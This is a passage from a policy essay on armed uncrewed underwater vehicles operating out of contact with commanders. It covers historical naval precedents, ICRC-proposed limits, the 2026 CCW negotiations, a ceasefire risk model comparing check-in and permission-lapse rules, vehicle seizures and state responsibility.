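A second objection is that a captain can reinterpret orders, but a machine can't do so reliably. The usual example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of contact with Moscow near Cuba in October 1962 while American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around it. By one officer's account, the captain thought war might have started and wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details.

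Captains have also made mistakes because their news was out of date. The Confederate raider Shenandoah captured more than 20 American whaling ships in June 1865, over two months after General Lee surrendered. Its captain, James Waddell, had seen newspapers that reported the surrender, but they also carried President Davis's promise to fight on, so he continued. In August a British ship told him that the war was over. He stowed his guns and sailed to Liverpool to surrender.

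An uncrewed vehicle also has one advantage over the crew of B-59, who thought they might be about to die. It has nobody aboard to protect, so its designers can program it to hold fire whenever a condition is in doubt, and the worst result is a lost vehicle or a missed target. However, it can't detect a reason for doubt that nobody programmed it to check for.

More capable software on board might notice some of those reasons, but the commander would be less able to foresee what the vehicle will do, which would weaken the argument for control in advance. The ICRC holds that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain, and it is especially wary of machine learning that changes how a weapon works after an attack begins. A reasonable compromise would be to let the software reinterpret its orders only to refrain from attacking.

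### How fast knowledge ages

The commander's knowledge also gets older with every silent hour. Suppose that something relevant to the attack, such as a shipping route or the state of the war, changes about once a month on average. The chance that it has changed since a person last had a say is then:

| Time since the last human decision | Chance that something relevant has changed |
| --- | --- |
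| 9 minutes (a torpedo run) | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 3% |
| 10 days | 28% |
| 60 days | 86% |

The rate of once a month is only an illustration. It would be lower in an empty stretch of ocean and much higher in the last week of a war.

Supporters can reply that the vehicle collects more recent information about the water around it than the commander had at launch. For example, it can detect that traffic has doubled and stop attacking. But its sonar can't detect changes in the war itself, such as a new treaty. People have to send that information, and the vehicle receives it only at a check-in.

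Control exercised before launch is convincing for a torpedo, fairly convincing for a vehicle that hunts submarines for a day in a closed area, and weak for anything that waits for months near shipping. This fits existing practice, in which, according to the ICRC, people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their effect on civilians led governments to write special treaties about them.

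### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricting the rest. Some of these restrictions suit a vessel out of contact better than others.

| Proposed limit | Effect on a vessel out of contact |
| --- | --- |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Allows warships and submarines, rules out tankers and cargo ships |
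| Limited duration | Requires an expiry time |
| Limited area | Requires a boundary with a margin for position error |
| Limited situations, such as where no civilians are present | Favours deep water and closed areas over busy straits |
| Limited scale | Caps the number of strikes |
| Human supervision, with the ability to deactivate | Not possible between check-ins |

The first limit would matter considerably at sea. Ukraine has used uncrewed boats against tankers that carry Russian oil. If such a tanker is a lawful target, it is because of how it is being used, so the limit would rule out setting an autonomous weapon to look for it. The limit would not affect a boat that a person steers into the tanker.

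Of the limits the ICRC lists for autonomous weapons, human supervision is the hardest to reconcile with work underwater. The nearest substitute on its list is self-neutralisation, which guarantees that the weapon will eventually stop but does not let an operator stop it sooner.

### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the treaty's group of experts works from, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, and left open whether any future instrument would be binding.

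The ICRC welcomed much of the July version, which would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and would require human judgement and control. But in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects that the draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people. According to another UN transcript, Turkey joined the September consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

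The decision on what to do with the text fell to a conference in Geneva in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. The convention works by consensus, however, so 98 supporters can't outvote one opponent. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports these positions, some of them from diplomats who spoke to Politico:

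| Country | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Ireland, Brazil, Belgium, Austria | Wanted rules, but softened their positions in the final hours |
| France | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules |
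| Russia | Blocked formal negotiations all week |

The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, and the experts will report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the compromise as allowing two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026), which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

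American policy already includes something close to control in advance. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person can exercise before launch. It also barred weapons that attack only targets selected by a person from choosing new ones if the uncrewed platform carrying them lost communications.

Until at least 2028, armed vehicles will probably remain under the general law of war and the patchy 1907 convention on mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, has a protocol on mines, but it expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea.

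### A ceasefire with vehicles submerged

Suppose two countries sign a ceasefire that takes effect immediately, while one of them has ten armed vehicles submerged. Each vehicle has one check-in window a day, at a different time from the others, and makes contact in 80 per cent of its windows. The navy sends the order to stop during every window.

Twenty-four hours after commanders send a ceasefire order to ten armed vehicles, two on average will not have received it. After 48 hours, there is still a one-in-three chance that at least one has not. If each vehicle finds and attacks a target about once every 20 days until it receives the order, the chance that at least one attack breaks the ceasefire is 31 per cent.

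Crewed submarines have attacked after being ordered to stop. Germany ordered its U-boats to stop attacking on 4 May 1945. On 7 May, U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the Scottish coast, and its captain said he had never received the order.

The navy could have chosen other rules before launch. In the table, "permission" means the vehicle's authority to attack, which each successful check-in renews.

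| Rule | Longest a vehicle can stay armed after the signing | Chance of at least one attack | Cost during the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily check-in only | No limit | 31% | None beyond the check-ins |
| Check-in every 6 hours | No limit | 9% | Antenna raised four times as often |
| Daily check-in, lock the weapon and go home after a missed call | 24 hours | 22% | Only one patrol in nine lasts ten days |
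| Daily check-in, permission lapses after 24 hours | 24 hours | 18% | Unarmed 20% of the time |
| Daily check-in, permission lapses after 12 hours | 12 hours | 5% | Unarmed 60% of the time |
| Check-in every 6 hours, permission lapses after 12 hours | 12 hours | 8% | Antenna raised four times as often, unarmed 4% of the time |

Shorter intervals between contacts reduce the risk but don't cap it. If the satellite network fails on the day of the signing, all ten vehicles miss the order and stay armed. Only a rule that disarms the vehicles after a set time without contact limits how long they can stay armed.

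Letting permission lapse is better than sending the vehicle home after a missed call. A 24-hour permission protects the ceasefire better and leaves the vehicle in place to try again the next day. The last row of the table looks like the best compromise, although a navy that expects aircraft overhead may prefer to surface less often and accept more unarmed hours.

A one-way VLF broadcast could renew the permission more discreetly, because the vehicles would not have to transmit. If the enemy jammed the broadcast, the vehicles would disarm, and the navy would lose its patrol without breaking the ceasefire.

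Diplomats could also reduce the risk by having the ceasefire begin three days after the signing. Even with only the daily check-in, this would cut the chance of an attack to about 0.3 per cent, but the war would last three more days. They could also warn the other side that some vehicles might not have received the order yet. That would make a late attack easier to explain, but it would reveal that the vehicles are there. None of these measures helps with mines that cannot receive orders, which need an expiry date and an accurate chart.

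### When another navy takes the vehicle

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The US survey ship Bowditch was in sight and about to recover the glider. Its crew asked for the glider back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. The US government said the glider was government property with sovereign immunity, the protection from seizure that warships have. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering shipping. It returned the glider five days later.

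Iran gave a similar reason in 2022, when its navy picked up two American Saildrones in the Red Sea. It returned them the next day, after US destroyers arrived. The claim is easier to make about an uncrewed vessel, because one that is out of contact but working normally looks much like a lost one.

A seizure has less serious consequences when the vessel has no crew. When North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo in 1968, one sailor died and 82 spent 11 months as prisoners. The American underwater glider that China seized in 2016 cost roughly $150,000, and the dispute was over within a week.

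The law is less helpful to the owner in another country's territorial waters, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag. A submerged vehicle that drifts into those waters breaks this rule without its owner knowing. The coastal state may order a foreign warship to leave, but a vehicle that is out of contact won't receive the order. It is unsettled whether a small vehicle has a warship's immunity.

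### Whose vehicle it was

In December 2020 a fisherman found an underwater glider more than two metres long near the Indonesian island of Selayar. No country had to explain its presence, although outside analysts thought it closely resembled a Chinese type. The head of the Indonesian navy said it had no markings to show who had made it.

Attribution matters more when someone is hurt. In April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. American divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iran's. When the International Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2003, it called this evidence of Iran's responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

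The owner of a vehicle that is out of contact, like the owner of a mine, may not know whether an object that has been found is its own. If a government is asked about a wreck on a beach while one of its vehicles isn't due to report for several days, it can honestly answer only "possibly", which is hard to distinguish from evasion.

### Who answers for the damage

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not their equipment is still under control. The main excuse is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible for the state to meet its obligations. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state can't claim force majeure if it helped bring the situation about or took the risk of it happening.

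Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare for the boats that reached Romania. Jamming near Sevastopol was foreseeable, so this would probably fail as a legal excuse, though it may help politically. Ukraine accepted responsibility for the boat at Lefkada. In both cases the boats were identifiable and Ukraine wanted to keep its neighbours' support. Albania had no such reason to accept responsibility after the Corfu Channel explosions, and did not agree to pay Britain until 1992.

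On the public record, no uncrewed vessel appears to have attacked a ship after a ceasefire, and no stray one appears to have started fighting between two states. No one has reported a captured vehicle exploding on the deck of the ship that lifted it aboard, though the fishermen at Lefkada ran a similar risk.
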